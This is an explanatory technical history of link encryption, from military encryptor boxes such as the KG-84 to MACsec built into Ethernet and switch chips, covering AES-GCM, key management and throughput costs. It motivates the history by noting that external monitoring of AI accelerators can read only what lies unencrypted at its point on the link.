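# How Link Encryption Moved from Separate Boxes into Network and Accelerator Chips, and What That Suggests for External Controls on AI Accelerators

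## What link encryption does and where it can sit

Link encryption encrypts everything that crosses one physical connection between two pieces of equipment. The equipment at one end turns readable data (plaintext) into scrambled data (ciphertext) and the equipment at the other end turns it back, so anyone who taps the cable collects ciphertext. For decades, organisations that wanted this bought separate boxes and put one at each end of the line. The encryption now happens inside ordinary chips: Ethernet transceivers and switch chips, the network cards of servers, and the ports that connect processors to AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large AI models.

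Where traffic is encrypted determines who can read it. This matters for AI governance because some proposals for checking how companies use accelerators rely on a device attached to the accelerator's links, and that device can read no more than any other equipment at the same point on the link.

### One packet, from server to server

Take an application on server A that sends data to an application on server B, with one switch between them.

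The data starts in A's memory. Normally the application makes a system call, which hands the job to the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel copies the data into its own buffers. *Enabling Kernel Bypass Networking on gem5* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists these calls and copies among the bottlenecks of Linux networking. Software such as the Data Plane Development Kit avoids them by letting the network card work directly on the application's buffers. The data then also bypasses any encryption built into the kernel.

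The data then travels to the network card (NIC) over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects a processor to cards and accelerators over 1 to 32 serial lanes. *JingZhao* (2024), a paper on prototyping network cards, describes the exchange. Software puts a request in a queue in memory and writes to a register on the card, called the "doorbell". The card fetches the request, reads the data from the server's memory, adds a header, sends the data, and writes a completion notice back into memory. The processor takes no part in the copying, which is called direct memory access (DMA).

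So unless software has already encrypted the data, it crosses the bus and sits on the card unencrypted. *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) describes PCIe's error detection and acknowledgements, which make sure packets arrive. These checks catch accidental errors, but they don't protect against someone who deliberately alters a packet and recomputes the check value to match.

From the card the packet goes to the PHY, the circuit that converts between bits and signals on a cable. On a fibre link, an optical module then turns the signals into light. At the switch, another PHY recovers the bits, and the switch ASIC, the chip that forwards packets, reads the destination address, picks an output port and sends the packet out through it. Server B runs the sequence in reverse. In the usual design, described in *The NIC should be part of the OS* (2025), the card reads the packet, sorts it into one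 of several queues and copies it into memory by DMA. The operating system picks it up there after an interrupt or by polling the queue.

Encryption can start or stop at nearly every one of these handovers.

| Encryption runs from … to … | Who still handles plaintext | What carries only ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Application to application | The two applications, and whoever controls the memory of either server | Both PCIe buses, both cards, the cables, the switch |
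| Kernel to kernel | All the software on both servers | The same buses, cards, cables and switch |
| Processor's PCIe port to the card's PCIe port (PCIe IDE) | The server's software, the card, and everything beyond the card | One PCIe bus |
| Network card to network card | Both servers, their buses and their cards | The cables and the switch |
| Port to port on one cable (MACsec) | The machines at both ends of that cable, including the switch | One cable |
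| Outboard box to outboard box | Everything on the server's side of each box, including the short cable that joins them | Whatever lies between the boxes |

In the rows where the switch carries only ciphertext, the sender must leave the addresses unencrypted so the switch can forward the packet.

### Link encryption and end-to-end encryption

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines link encryption as stepwise protection. A host or relay encrypts the data before sending it, and the next relay decrypts it on arrival and encrypts it again for the next link, perhaps with a different key or algorithm. With end-to-end encryption, the data stays encrypted from the source until the intended destination decrypts it, so the two ends need not depend on anyone in between to protect it.

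A path through two switches has three links, so link encryption on that path requires three keys, three encryptions and three decryptions, and the data is unencrypted inside both switches. Teaching material from the Open University names the exposure at each node and the number of keys as the main drawbacks, and notes that the repeated work requires hardware to keep up. In return, link encryption encrypts everything on the cable except the data-link header, including the network addresses, whatever network protocol the traffic uses.

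The two methods fail in different places, so people can use both. The Open University recommends encrypting the user's data at the host with an end-to-end key and also sending the packet under link encryption. Each node can then read the headers it needs but not the data.

Many real arrangements fall between the definitions. IPsec is a family of standards for encrypting traffic at the level of Internet Protocol (IP) packets. Shirey lists it as end-to-end encryption, which is correct when the two communicating hosts run it themselves. But a company may also run it between gateways at two offices, so traffic is encrypted across the many links between the gateways but is plaintext on the office networks behind them.

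The span of the encryption also doesn't determine what kind of hardware performs it. CANEWARE, a system the US Department of Defense developed in the 1980s, gave each host its own external encryption device, and Shirey classifies it as end-to-end.

### Inside the host, beneath its software, or in a box outside

The usual terms for where encryption can sit come from the IPsec architecture document, *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* (RFC 4301; Kent and Seo, 2005), which lists three places to implement IPsec.

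The native option is built into the host's own IP software, so it requires access to that software's source code. It suits both hosts and gateways, though Kent and Seo think hosts gain most from it.

"Bump-in-the-stack" puts IPsec underneath the existing IP software, between it and the network card drivers. This doesn't require the IP software's source code, so it works for old systems. It is usually used in hosts.

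A "bump-in-the-wire" is a dedicated security processor placed in the line itself. Kent and Seo describe it as common in military systems and present in some commercial ones. It usually has its own IP address. When it serves a single host, it behaves much like a bump in the stack, but when it serves a router or firewall, it must act as a security gateway. Shirey draws a simpler and probably more useful distinction, based on whether the protected system has to be modified. A bump in the stack modifies the system without touching its source code, while an outboard device requires no modification. Shirey adds that military-grade link encryption has mainly used outboard devices.

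A network card that encrypts outgoing packets fits none of the three descriptions well. It sits inside the server, but it is separate hardware that the traffic has to pass through. Much of the equipment that replaced the separate boxes is hard to classify for the same reason.

Every placement creates a boundary between a protected side (also called red or plaintext) and an unprotected side (black or ciphertext). At this boundary, IPsec follows an administrator's rules to protect each packet, let it through unchanged, or discard it. A device at the boundary can therefore block traffic as well as encrypt it.

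### AES-GCM, the cipher behind most of these schemes

Nearly all the hardware in this history uses AES-GCM, a cipher that encrypts data and also proves that nobody has changed it. Preuß Mattsson, in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, calls it the most widely used algorithm of this kind in the world. Dworkin (2007) specifies it in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

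AES is a block cipher. It uses a secret key to turn any 128-bit block into another 128-bit block that looks random to anyone without the key. GCM is a way of applying AES to messages of other lengths. The sender needs the plaintext, a key that the receiver also holds, and a nonce, which is a number, normally 96 bits long, that must never repeat under one key. The sender may also include additional data, such as addresses and sequence numbers, that the receiver must be able to trust but equipment along the way must be able to read. The procedure is as follows.

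1. The sender appends a 32-bit counter to the nonce, which makes one 128-bit block. The block with counter value 1 is kept back for the last step. The data uses 2, 3, 4 and so on.
2. The sender runs AES on each counter block. The outputs, laid end to end, are the keystream.
3. The sender combines keystream and plaintext bit by bit with exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 0 when two bits agree and 1 when they differ. Plaintext 1010 with keystream 0110 becomes 1100. The ciphertext comes out exactly as long as the plaintext.
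4. For the authentication tag, the sender runs AES on a block of 128 zeros to get a secret value H. The additional data, the ciphertext and their two lengths, cut into 128-bit blocks X₁ to Xₘ, then go into one sum: S = X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H. The dot stands for multiplication in a finite field of 2¹²⁸ elements.
5. The sender XORs S with the AES output for the block kept back in step 1. The result, up to 128 bits long, is the tag.

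The receiver recomputes the tag from what arrived and compares it with the tag that was sent. If they match, XORing the ciphertext with the same keystream restores the plaintext. If even one bit of the ciphertext, the readable data or the nonce has changed, the tags almost certainly will not match, and the receiver gets an error instead of data.

Confidentiality depends on the sender never reusing a nonce under the same key. Reuse gives both messages the same keystream, and XORing the ciphertexts cancels it out: C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. For example, the keystream 0110 encrypts 1010 as 1100 and 0011 as 0101. XORing the two ciphertexts gives 1001, the same as XORing the two plaintexts. Anyone who has both ciphertexts and knows or guesses one message can work out the other.

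The damage to the tags is worse. XORing the two tags cancels the AES output from step 5 and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown, because an eavesdropper can see every other term. An attacker who solves it can make valid tags for forged messages. Flipping a bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of plaintext, so an attacker who knows the plaintext of a captured message can replace it with any text of the same length. H depends only on the key, so reusing a nonce once exposes all traffic under that key to forgery. Dworkin ranks nonce uniqueness as almost as important as key secrecy.

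Hardware designers normally avoid repeating a nonce by using a counter. Dworkin suggests 32 bits that identify the device, followed by a 64-bit counter that increases with every packet. A device that loses power and restarts its counter from zero under the old key will still repeat nonces, so Dworkin requires it either to recover its last counter value or to stop encrypting until it has a new key.

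The alternative is to pick nonces at random, which limits each key to 2³² messages to keep accidental repeats unlikely. A 400 Gb/s link full of 1,500-byte packets reaches that limit in a little over two minutes. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called the limit a significant problem. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant with 256-bit blocks and 192-bit nonces, but no draft text existed as of June 2026.

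*AES-GCM-SIV* (Gueron, Langley and Lindell, 2019) specifies two ciphers that withstand a repeated nonce. With either one, the sender has to process the whole message before it can send the first encrypted byte, which is awkward for a chip that handles packets as they stream through.

GCM has no such delay, which largely explains why chip designers favour it. No counter block depends on any other, so a chip can run many AES circuits in parallel. When the nonce is predictable, the chip can compute the keystream before the packet arrives. Separate multipliers can work on parts of the sum in step 4. Decryption uses AES in the same direction as encryption, so one circuit design serves for both. *The Security and Performance of the Galois/Counter Mode of Operation (Full Version)* (McGrew and Viega, 2004) modelled a network encryption module with data from real Internet traffic and found GCM the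 most efficient mode for high-speed packet networks. McGrew and Viega invented GCM, so they are not neutral judges, but its wide adoption since then supports their finding.

### What an observer between the endpoints can read

Without a key, anyone observing traffic between the point where it is encrypted and the point where it is decrypted sees only ciphertext, its size and timing, and any headers the sender left readable. This applies equally to a spy tapping a cable, a network operator looking for faults, and an inspector whom both ends have agreed to admit.

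Message sizes and timing can still reveal a good deal. GCM ciphertext is as long as its plaintext, so an observer can measure each message to the byte. The observer can also count the messages and see when they start and stop. The encrypting party can hide some of this information. Kent and Seo describe how a tunnel between two gateways hides each packet's ultimate source and destination, how padding disguises its length, and how dummy packets can fill gaps in the traffic. They call this protection partial, and note that a tunnel carrying many users' traffic resists traffic analysis better than a separate tunnel for each connection.

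An observer without a key can also cut the cable, or delay or drop packets. If the observer changes a packet, the receiver can detect it because the authentication tag will not match. Resending a recorded packet later works only if the receiver does not check sequence numbers, and IPsec receivers can check them.

Moving the encryption point therefore changes where traffic can be read. A monitoring device on the cable between a server's network card and the switch can read every packet if encryption starts at the switch's outgoing port. If the network card does the encrypting, the device gets only packet lengths and timestamps. To read more, its owner must either move it to the server's side of the card or obtain a key from one end of the encrypted link.

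## Separate encryption boxes, from the KG-84 to Ethernet encryptors

A standalone encryptor is a bump-in-the-wire with a case of its own, one connector for plaintext and another for ciphertext.

### The KG-84

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the KG-84 in the early 1980s for the Department of Defense and NATO, and the US Army and Navy began using it in early 1984. Crypto Museum's *KG-84* describes an aluminium case of about 38 × 19.5 × 19 cm that weighs 10.4 kg.

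A terminal or computer connects to the plaintext (red) half of the box. This half also contains the cipher circuitry, so data is already encrypted when it reaches the bridge, the circuit that joins the two halves. The ciphertext (black) half drives the telephone line, microwave link or satellite channel. Incoming traffic takes the same route in reverse, and the box can handle both directions at once. Each half has its own power supply, control circuits and backplane, inside shielded compartments, so that electrical traces of the plaintext don't leak onto the outgoing line. The bridge also passes the clock signals that both halves need.

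To load a key, an operator plugs a handheld device called the KYK-13 into a socket on the front panel, picks one of four storage slots, and presses a switch marked INITIATE. The operator can then take the KYK-13 away. A battery preserves the keys if the power fails. If someone is about to capture the box, the operator pulls out the ZEROIZE switch and pushes it down, which erases the keys at once.

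The KG-84 is unclassified until it is loaded with keys, and then it takes on their classification. The military tracks each box as a controlled item even when it holds no keys. Only two of the KG-84's circuit boards hold restricted chips, which run a secret cipher called SAVILLE.

The two boxes must also stay synchronised, because a receiver that loses its place in the stream outputs garbage until the pair resynchronises. jproc.ca's *KG84A (Tri-Tac)* shows a separate accessory that detected lost synchronisation and resynchronised up to two boxes. The KG-84C, a 1988 version, added built-in detection. It also added a plaintext bypass, so the presence of a KG-84C on a line did not by itself prove that the traffic was encrypted.

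The KG-84 ran at up to 64,000 baud (here, bits per second) with an external clock and 32,000 with its own. Crypto Museum gives the 1988 price of a KG-84A as US$5,000 in its main text and US$3,600 in its specifications. jproc.ca also gives $3,600, but both sites list the same 1988 Marine Corps order among their references, so the two figures may not be independent. A link needed two boxes, so encrypting one line cost somewhere between $7,200 and $10,000.

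At first, civilian contractors could get such equipment only from the government, in limited numbers. NSA's *Telecommunications Protection Bulletin* (1985) announced that the manufacturers could sell the KG-84A to contractors directly, and that NSA would supply the keys. It also listed commercial link encryptors that used DES, the public US government cipher of the time. Paradyne's box, for lines up to 64 kb/s, cost about $2,500. M/A-COM Linkabit's box, for 1.544 Mb/s lines, cost $9,000 to $10,000 and took its keys from punched paper tape.

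The same bulletin described a new programme under which companies would build NSA-approved cryptography into their own products. NSA wanted secure communications systems, "not just security add-ons as an afterthought". So in 1984, before most of the boxes described below existed, the largest buyer of separate boxes was already asking for more integrated encryption.

### The KIV-7, a KG-84 that fits in a drive bay

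AlliedSignal's KIV-7 was one of the first products from that programme. The company designed it in 1992, according to jproc.ca's *KIV-7 Family*, and sold it as an "embeddable" KG-84. It was the size of a CD-ROM drive and fit into an empty bay of an ordinary PC. It weighed about 1.4 kg, typically drew 3 watts, and could exchange traffic with older KG-84s, with some limitations that Crypto Museum's *KIV-7* attributes to the KIV-7's first processor chip.

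With the KIV-7, security no longer depended only on guarding the unit. The device generates a random key, encrypts the traffic keys in its memory with it, and stores the random key on a removable plastic "ignition key". The unit can't transmit if the operator removes the ignition key, and one unit's ignition key doesn't work in another.

Later models kept the format but ran faster. The first KIV-7 ran at up to 512 kb/s, the KIV-7HS, from about 1998, at up to 1.544 Mb/s, its successor at up to 2.048 Mb/s, and the KIV-7M of 2006 at up to 50 Mb/s.

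The KIV-7 moved encryption into the computer's case, but it was still a separate product with its own keys, and plaintext had to reach it over a connector. Manufacturers also sold frames for mounting two, four or eight of these "embeddable" modules together in an equipment rack.

### Packet networks: the ARPANET, Xerox and Digital

The KG-84 and the first KIV-7s protect a single line between two fixed points. On a packet network, they would encrypt the addresses switches need.

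BBN, a research firm, built the first packet encryptor for the ARPANET, the US defence-funded network that preceded the internet. Design began in 1973 and the system was operational by 1976, according to historian Bradley Fidler's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (Xconomy, 2019). Several of the engineers recall the device, the Private Line Interface, in *Network Encryption*, a collection of mailing-list messages. It had a processor on the classified side, a military encryption unit in the middle, and a second processor on the unclassified side. It encrypted the payload but left the ARPANET header readable. One intelligence network used it to reach a distant site over the ARPANET and avoid paying for a private 50 kb/s line.

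The device sat between a host computer and the network's switch. Yost's *Computer Security, Part 2* summarises DuPont and Fidler's argument that this placement at the "edge" set the pattern for later network cryptography, including on the internet.

Its successors aimed to reduce the work of loading keys by hand. Stephen Kent, who worked on this at BBN and later co-wrote the IPsec architecture, recalls an experimental device from 1975 to 1980 that fetched its keys from a central server. Another programme, Blacker, put the cipher hardware on the encryptor's internal bus as a peripheral, but fielded no devices until the late 1980s.

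On local networks, encryption boxes were placed at individual desks. Xerox developed its Encryption Unit in the mid-1980s and introduced it around 1989. Shoch (2022), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 39, Issue 4*, describes it as a box between a host and its Ethernet transceiver, with custom chips and keys that people had to distribute by hand. It let a government office carry classified and unclassified messages on one network, where previously it might have needed separate ones. A user started the unit with an ignition key, and the unit erased its secrets and set off an alarm if someone tampered with it. Tech Monitor reported a price of $5,000.

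An office needed one unit for each terminal, so protecting 100 terminals would cost $500,000. The network needed no modification, but NSA had to approve every sale. Tech Monitor noted that customers could buy the unit only for government work.

Digital Equipment Corporation aimed at a wider market with its Ethernet Secure Network Controller, the DESNC. The Press' *LAN security* (1988) reported that it would reach New Zealand later that year if the US State Department approved the export. Its developer published an unusually frank account of the design, Herbison (1990), in *Developing Ethernet Enhanced-Security System*. Each controller had four ports for computers and one for the network, and worked with any protocol that ran over Ethernet. When computer A first sent a frame to computer B, the sequence was:

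1. A's controller held the frame and asked a central server for permission.
2. The server checked the security manager's policy. If the policy allowed the connection, the server sent A's controller a fresh key, along with a copy encrypted for B's controller.
3. A's controller forwarded that copy, and the two controllers confirmed that they held the same key.
4. A's controller encrypted the frame and sent it. B's controller decrypted it, checked it for changes, and passed it to B.

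Later frames between A and B used the same key, with no need for the server until the key approached its expiry.

The DESNC therefore controlled traffic as well as encrypting it. If the policy did not allow two machines to communicate, the controller did not forward their frames. This worked only for machines plugged into a controller. Two computers connected directly to the Ethernet cable could exchange any traffic without involving the controllers or the server.

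Much of Herbison's paper is about fitting encryption into a network that other equipment also uses. The controller leaves the source and destination addresses readable, because otherwise every machine would have to decrypt every frame to find out whether it was the recipient. It also sends a readable copy of the rest of the original header, so that network management tools can still monitor network use. A second, encrypted copy reveals any tampering with the readable one. Someone monitoring the cable can therefore read the addresses and the type of traffic, but not the contents.

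Encryption also makes frames longer, and Ethernet allowed no more than 1,518 bytes. Digital split each long frame in two and had the receiving controller reassemble it, which kept every application working but doubled the number of frames needed to carry that data. The check for changes was a 16-bit code, so a random alteration had about one chance in 65,000 of getting through. This was weak by later standards, since an AES-GCM tag can be 128 bits long.

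### Ethernet and IP encryptors in the 2000s

Few organisations bought encryptors for Ethernet. In a mailing-list thread about them, Wheeler and Wheeler (2005) quote the engineer Joseph Tardo, who called the market "notoriously small". They reply with an older exception, IBM's internal network, where every link leaving the premises had to be encrypted. By one claim, that network contained more than half of the world's encryptors.

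Demand for Ethernet encryptors grew as telephone companies began to sell Ethernet connections between offices. SafeNet launched a line of them in June 2006. Security Magazine's *Ethernet Encryptors* (2006) describes the line as a product for financial, pharmaceutical, legal and government customers. The boxes sat between a company's router and the carrier's network and used AES with 256-bit keys. Tech Monitor gave list prices of around $50,000 for 1 Gb/s, $15,000 to $20,000 for 100 Mb/s, and under $10,000 for 10 Mb/s. Thales had launched a 1 Gb/s box that January, and by 2008 the *Datacryptor Ethernet User Manual* (2008) covered a 10 Gb/s model.

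The boxes work in pairs. A router sends an ordinary Ethernet frame into the first box, which leaves the addresses alone, encrypts the payload, and usually adds a few bytes. The carrier uses the addresses to deliver the frame. The second box decrypts the payload, removes any extra bytes, and passes the original frame to the router at the other end.

Sillaber (2012), in *L2 payload encryption -not p2p*, told other network operators that the boxes on the market added from 4 to more than 18 bytes per frame, and warned of lost bandwidth and dropped packets, although Tech Monitor's report lists "zero overhead" among the advantages of this kind of encryption. Eighteen bytes add 28% to a 64-byte frame and about 1% to a 1,500-byte one. Since a full AES-GCM tag takes 16 bytes, a box that adds only 4 to 8 must be using a shortened tag or none.

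The alternative was an IP encryptor, which uses IPsec to put an encrypted packet inside a new IP packet. The traffic can then cross any IP network, including the public internet. Fratto's *CipherOptics Encrypts Ethernet* explains that this was harder to install because it usually required changes to a company's IP addressing and because traffic that didn't use IP needed extra wrapping.

IPsec could also be slow. Thales' *High Speed Ethernet WAN* (2022) cites a Rochester Institute of Technology comparison in which IPsec multiplied latency by 6 to 13. Throughput fell to 73% of the theoretical maximum with 256-byte frames, 47% with 128-byte frames and 27% with 64-byte frames. Small frames suffer most because IPsec adds a fixed amount of data and processing to each frame. Thales sells Ethernet encryptors, so it had a motive to pick these results. Vendors were also involved in the testing. Troell's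 *Data encryption performance* describes a Rochester project that began in 2005, when SafeNet asked the institute to compare SafeNet's dedicated boxes with encryption inside a Cisco switch.

Ethernet encryptors added much less delay. atmedia, a German manufacturer, specifies at most 0.04 milliseconds per device at 100 Mb/s. A pair would add at most 0.08 milliseconds, about the time light takes to travel through 16 km of fibre.

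They required more of the network between them. *Data Center Interconnect (DCI) encryption* (2010) reproduces one vendor's requirements. The carrier could not change the Ethernet addresses, look inside the payload, or deliver frames out of order. Any equipment that gave some traffic priority had to go outside the pair of encryptors, because prioritising can reorder frames. A company could therefore use such boxes over an Ethernet service or its own fibre, but had trouble with a carrier service that routed its IP packets.

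### What a box offers and what it costs

Because a box needs nothing from the equipment around it, a company can add encryption without replacing that equipment. A box can also take over encryption that the equipment was already doing. In 2010 Network Computing reported on a provider whose routers were struggling to encrypt its traffic. Internet phone calls had grown to a quarter of its packets, though only 10% of its bandwidth. The provider moved the encryption to SafeNet boxes and kept IPsec for slower links and for traffic to other companies.

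A separate box can also be inspected separately. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2011) covered a range of encryptors made by the Australian company Senetas, but not the customers' routers and servers. A customer could therefore replace those routers without changing the certified product.

A separate box can also keep keys out of the computers it serves. Computers behind a DESNC never held the keys that protected their traffic, so an intruder who took over one could not read other machines' encrypted frames. The intruder could still read everything that computer sent or received, since it handled plaintext. Herbison notes that anyone who compromised a controller might compromise the computers behind it, though not the rest of the network, so each controller needed as much physical protection as the machines it served.

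The most obvious cost of separate boxes is that every link needs two. At SafeNet's list price, one encrypted 1 Gb/s link cost about $100,000. Five offices that all connect directly to one another have ten links, so they would need 20 point-to-point boxes. Some manufacturers reduced the number of boxes with multipoint models, and atmedia's could encrypt traffic among as many as 1,000 peers.

Each box also takes up rack space, uses power, and is another device for staff to configure and monitor. One of the 1.544 Mb/s encryptors on NSA's 1984 list drew 85 watts. Later boxes had their own management ports, and SafeNet advertised a central console for all of its encryption products.

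Speed was the recurring expense. Encryption became far cheaper relative to the traffic it protected, but each faster link needed a faster box:

| Box | On sale | Top speed | Price of one box | Price per Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-84A | 1984 | 64 kb/s | $3,600 or $5,000 (1988) | $56,000 or $78,000 |
| M/A-COM Linkabit LC76A | 1984 | 1.544 Mb/s | $9,000–10,000 | about $6,000 |
| KIV-7HS | about 1998 | 1.544 Mb/s | $3,355 | about $2,200 |
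| SafeNet Ethernet Encryptor | 2006 | 100 Mb/s | $15,000–20,000 | $150–200 |
| SafeNet Ethernet Encryptor | 2006 | 1 Gb/s | about $50,000 | about $50 |

These prices are not adjusted for inflation and cover boxes with both military and commercial ciphers, so only the large differences are meaningful. From the KG-84A to the 1 Gb/s SafeNet box, the price per megabit fell about a thousandfold, while the price of a box rose at least tenfold.

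A small market had to pay for each new generation of hardware. In a comment on the 2010 data centre article, a reader counted seven vendors of 10 Gb/s point-to-point Ethernet encryptors but only three hardware platforms among them. Lance (2014) reported a growing number of government inquiries about 100 Gb/s models. Manufacturers did reach that speed, and Rohde & Schwarz still sells separate encryptors for up to two 100 Gb/s connections, but a customer who moves to a faster link than the boxes support has to replace the box at each end.

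## MACsec in Ethernet transceivers, switch chips and optical modules

The Ethernet encryptors of the 2000s worked in matched pairs, and the number of bytes they added to each frame varied by product. In 2006 the IEEE, the engineering body that standardises Ethernet, published a common format, IEEE 802.1AE. It is usually called MACsec, after media access control (MAC), the part of Ethernet that handles addressed frames. The standard makes one cipher mandatory, AES-GCM with a 128-bit key, so ports from different companies should be able to exchange encrypted traffic. But WWT, an equipment reseller, still advises operators against mixing vendors on a link unless someone has validated the combination.

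A public format also let chip companies build the encryption into parts that every port needed anyway.

### One frame through MACsec

Suppose switch A sends a frame to switch B over one cable. The frame consists of a 6-byte destination address, a 6-byte source address, a type field, the data, and a 4-byte checksum for detecting accidental errors, in that order. Before the frame leaves, A's port does the following.

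1. It picks the key currently in use and takes the next packet number from a counter.
2. It inserts a security tag, the SecTAG, straight after the addresses.
3. It encrypts the rest of the frame, including the type field and any VLAN tag (a short field that carries the frame's virtual network and priority).
4. It computes a 16-byte authentication tag over the addresses, the SecTAG and the ciphertext, and puts it after the ciphertext.
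5. It computes a new checksum for the longer frame and sends it.

The SecTAG has up to 16 bytes, in five parts:

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 2 bytes | Marks the frame as a MACsec frame |
| Flags and association number | 1 byte | Six bits of flags, and two bits that identify the key |
| Short length | 1 byte | Gives the length of the protected data if it is under 48 bytes, so the receiver can ignore padding |
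| Packet number | 4 bytes | Counts the frames sent under this key |
| Secure channel identifier | 8 bytes, optional | Identifies the sender by a 48-bit Ethernet address and a 16-bit port number |

With the default cipher, MACsec builds the 96-bit GCM nonce from the sender's 64-bit identifier and the 32-bit packet number. The nonce must never repeat under one key. The identifier keeps two senders that share a key from producing the same nonce, and the packet number keeps each sender from reusing one. On a cable with only two ends, the sender can leave the identifier out of the frame to save 8 bytes, because the receiver already has it and both ends still use it in the nonce.

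B's port then makes its checks in a fixed order, which IEEE's *Draft Standard for Local and metropolitan area networks* (2010) sets out:

1. It looks for a SecTAG. By default it discards frames without one. The messages that agree keys travel outside MACsec and are an exception.
2. It uses the association number and the sender's identifier to select the key.
3. It compares the packet number with the lowest one it will still accept, and discards the frame if the number is lower. This stops an attacker from recording a frame and sending it again later.
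4. It recomputes the authentication tag, compares it with the one in the frame, and decrypts the data.
5. If the tag matches, it raises the lowest acceptable number and passes the original frame on.

The update comes last because, if a port raised the limit as soon as it read a packet number, an attacker could send one forged frame with a very high number and make the port reject every genuine frame that followed. By default the port accepts no late frames, but an administrator can widen the window for networks that deliver frames out of order.

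MACsec always authenticates data, but encryption is optional. According to IEEE (2018), when encryption is off, network analysis tools that understand the format can read the data but cannot alter it without the receiver detecting the change. An operator who wants outsiders to inspect a link could choose this mode, but anyone else with access to the cable could then read the data too.

According to IEEE, MACsec does not conceal that a frame was sent, its source and destination addresses, or the length of its data, even with encryption on. A 2023 amendment, which IEEE's *802.1AE* calls MAC Privacy Protection, deals with this gap.

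### What the additional bytes cost

A full SecTAG and authentication tag add 32 bytes to every frame.

The effect of this on throughput depends on everything that takes up time on the wire. Besides the frame itself, Ethernet needs 8 bytes of preamble before each frame and a gap of at least 12 bytes after it, for a total of at least 20 bytes.

- The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, so it takes up 84 bytes on the wire. With MACsec it takes up 116. A link that is full of these frames can carry 84/116, or 72%, as many of them as before, a loss of about 28%. At 100 Gb/s the maximum falls from about 149 million frames a second to 108 million.
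- A 1,518-byte frame takes up 1,538 bytes without MACsec and 1,570 with it. The link can carry 98% as many, a loss of about 2%.

If the sender leaves out its identifier, the overhead is 24 bytes and the loss for the smallest frames is 22%.

So MACsec reduces throughput only slightly on a link that mostly carries large frames. The losses are also upper limits, since they only matter when the link is full.

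### From a long-term key to session keys

Someone had to carry a key loader to a KG-84, but MACsec ports get their session keys over the cable they will protect. They use the MACsec Key Agreement protocol, which is part of a separate standard, IEEE 802.1X. Both ends hold a long-term key, the connectivity association key (CAK), and the protocol starts from it to produce the secure association keys (SAKs) that encrypt the traffic.

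Cisco's *Identity-Based Networking Services* describes the sequence when someone plugs a laptop into an office switch:

1. The switch blocks everything from the laptop except login messages, which it relays to an authentication server.
2. When the login succeeds, the laptop and the server each compute the same master key. Both run it through the same function to get the CAK.
3. The switch relayed the login but could not see inside it, so it cannot compute the CAK. The server sends the CAK to the switch along with the message that accepts the laptop.
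4. The switch now acts as key server. It chooses the cipher and generates a SAK.
5. The switch encrypts the SAK with a key that it derives from the CAK, and sends it to the laptop. The laptop has the CAK too, so it can recover the SAK.
6. Both ports load the SAK and begin to encrypt.

Two routers can set up MACsec without an authentication server if an administrator enters the same connectivity association key (CAK) on both. The protocol then elects one of them as key server. WWT considers this workable for a few links, but recommends an authentication server for more.

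The ports replace the SAK from time to time without interrupting traffic. Each receiver can hold two SAKs at once. When the protocol has confirmed that the other end has loaded the new SAK, the sender starts using it and changes the two-bit association number in the SecTAG, which is the only signal to the receiver that the key has changed. IEEE requires the sender to make the change within the time it takes to send one minimum-size frame, without losing any frames.

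The two ends also exchange a keepalive message every two seconds. Cisco's switches end the session after about six seconds without an answer.

The administrator decides what happens when key agreement fails. Under Cisco's "Must Secure" policy, the switch refuses the connection, while under "Should Secure" it continues unencrypted. "Should Secure" makes sense during a gradual rollout, when many machines don't support MACsec yet, but it also lets anyone who can block the key agreement messages on the cable get the traffic in plaintext.

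### How quickly the packet numbers run out

A 32-bit packet number allows about 4.29 billion frames (2³²) per key. When they run out, the port stops carrying traffic until it has a new key. How long the numbers last depends on the speed of the link. The worst case is a link full of the smallest frames, which take up 116 bytes, or 928 bits, each:

2³² frames × 928 bits ≈ 4 trillion bits

| Link speed | Time until the numbers run out |
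|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 6.6 minutes |
| 100 Gb/s | 40 seconds |
| 400 Gb/s | 10 seconds |
| 800 Gb/s | 5 seconds |

The IEEE estimates that a 10 Gb/s link sending minimum-size frames uses up MACsec's 32-bit packet numbers in about 5 minutes, which matches a calculation that leaves out the 32 bytes MACsec adds to each frame. The numbers last longer with 1,518-byte frames, but an 800 Gb/s link still uses them up in a little over a minute.

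At 10 Gb/s this was a minor nuisance. At higher speeds it became a problem because IEEE provides for key changes no more than once every 10 seconds. A 400 Gb/s link filled with small frames would need a new key about that often, and an 800 Gb/s link would need one more often than the protocol allows.

The IEEE draft gives two other practical reasons for a change. Changing keys so often might conflict with some organisations' security policies. Key agreement also pauses when an operator upgrades the software on a running switch, so the ports must use their existing keys during the upgrade.

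The 2013 amendment solved this with a 64-bit packet number. At 800 Gb/s, a link carrying only the smallest frames would take nearly 680 years to use all 2⁶⁴ numbers, so the timing of key changes becomes a policy choice. The nonce is still 96 bits long, but it now consists of a 32-bit sender identifier and the 64-bit packet number, the same split that Dworkin suggested for GCM in 2007.

The frame format did not change, because the sender transmits only the lower 32 bits of the packet number. The receiver works out the upper half, normally by assuming it has not changed. If the lower half was recently very high, say 4,294,967,000, and a frame arrives numbered 12, the counter has rolled over and the receiver adds one to the upper half. A wrong guess gives the wrong nonce, and the frame fails its check. This could happen after a very long run of lost frames, so the two ends also periodically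 send each other the upper half through key agreement.

### Readable inside every switch

MACsec encrypts each link separately, so every switch on the path handles the data in plaintext. Cisco (2009) advertised this as a feature of its Nexus 7000 data centre switches, which encrypted at full speed on all ports while packets stayed "clear inside the device".

The advantage is that the switch can still do everything it did before, including prioritizing traffic, collecting statistics, filtering by content, and inspecting whole packets. End-to-end encryption prevents most of this. However, an inspection device on the cable between two MACsec ports receives ciphertext.

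The drawback is that an intruder who takes over one switch can read and alter all the traffic passing through it. The authentication tag on the last link does not help, because it proves only that the neighbouring switch sent the frame and that the frame was not altered on that link. IEEE makes the related point that a device's policy for accepting frames from a switch should depend on how far that switch can be trusted to identify where the frames came from.

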